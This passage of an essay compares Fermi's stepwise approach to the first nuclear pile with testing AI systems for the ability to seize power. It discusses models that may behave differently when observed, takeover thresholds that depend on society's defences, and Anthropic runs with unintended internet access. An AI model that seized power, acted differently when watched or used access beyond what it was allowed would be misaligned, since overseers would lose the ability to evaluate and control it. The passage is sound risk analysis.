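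Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about the limits of Fermi's knowledge, and point out that he could have been wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo were about lithium-7. They do not claim he was wrong to take the risk, since the worst outcome was losing part of Chicago.

People who favour learning by testing can point to the thirty subcritical piles and the daily measurements, but gradual progress alone should not reassure them much, because k rose smoothly through 1 as the pile grew layer by layer. The gradual approach was useful because Fermi knew which quantity to plot, and because a small pile had the same k∞ as a large one. AI developers have no quantity that they know will fall to zero as a model approaches the ability to seize power. Unlike neutrons, their models may also behave differently when observed.

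Another difference is what determines the threshold. In a pile, it depends on the materials and the geometry, which the builders control. Whether an AI could seize power also depends on how well other people defend their computers, laboratories and institutions. Better defences would move the threshold further away, even if models kept improving. But an AI developer cannot measure those defences by testing its own model, and the defences can weaken as people hand more of their work to AI.

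Developers could test the beginnings of a theory by giving AI systems more real freedom in small steps, such as a larger budget or less supervision, and recording before each step what they expect the systems to do. Wrong predictions would be a clear reason to stop. Correct ones would not establish how the systems would act if they had a real chance to take over, because no step would include one. Anthropic's 141,006 runs with unintended internet access would have been an informative experiment of this kind if anyone had known about the access at the time.
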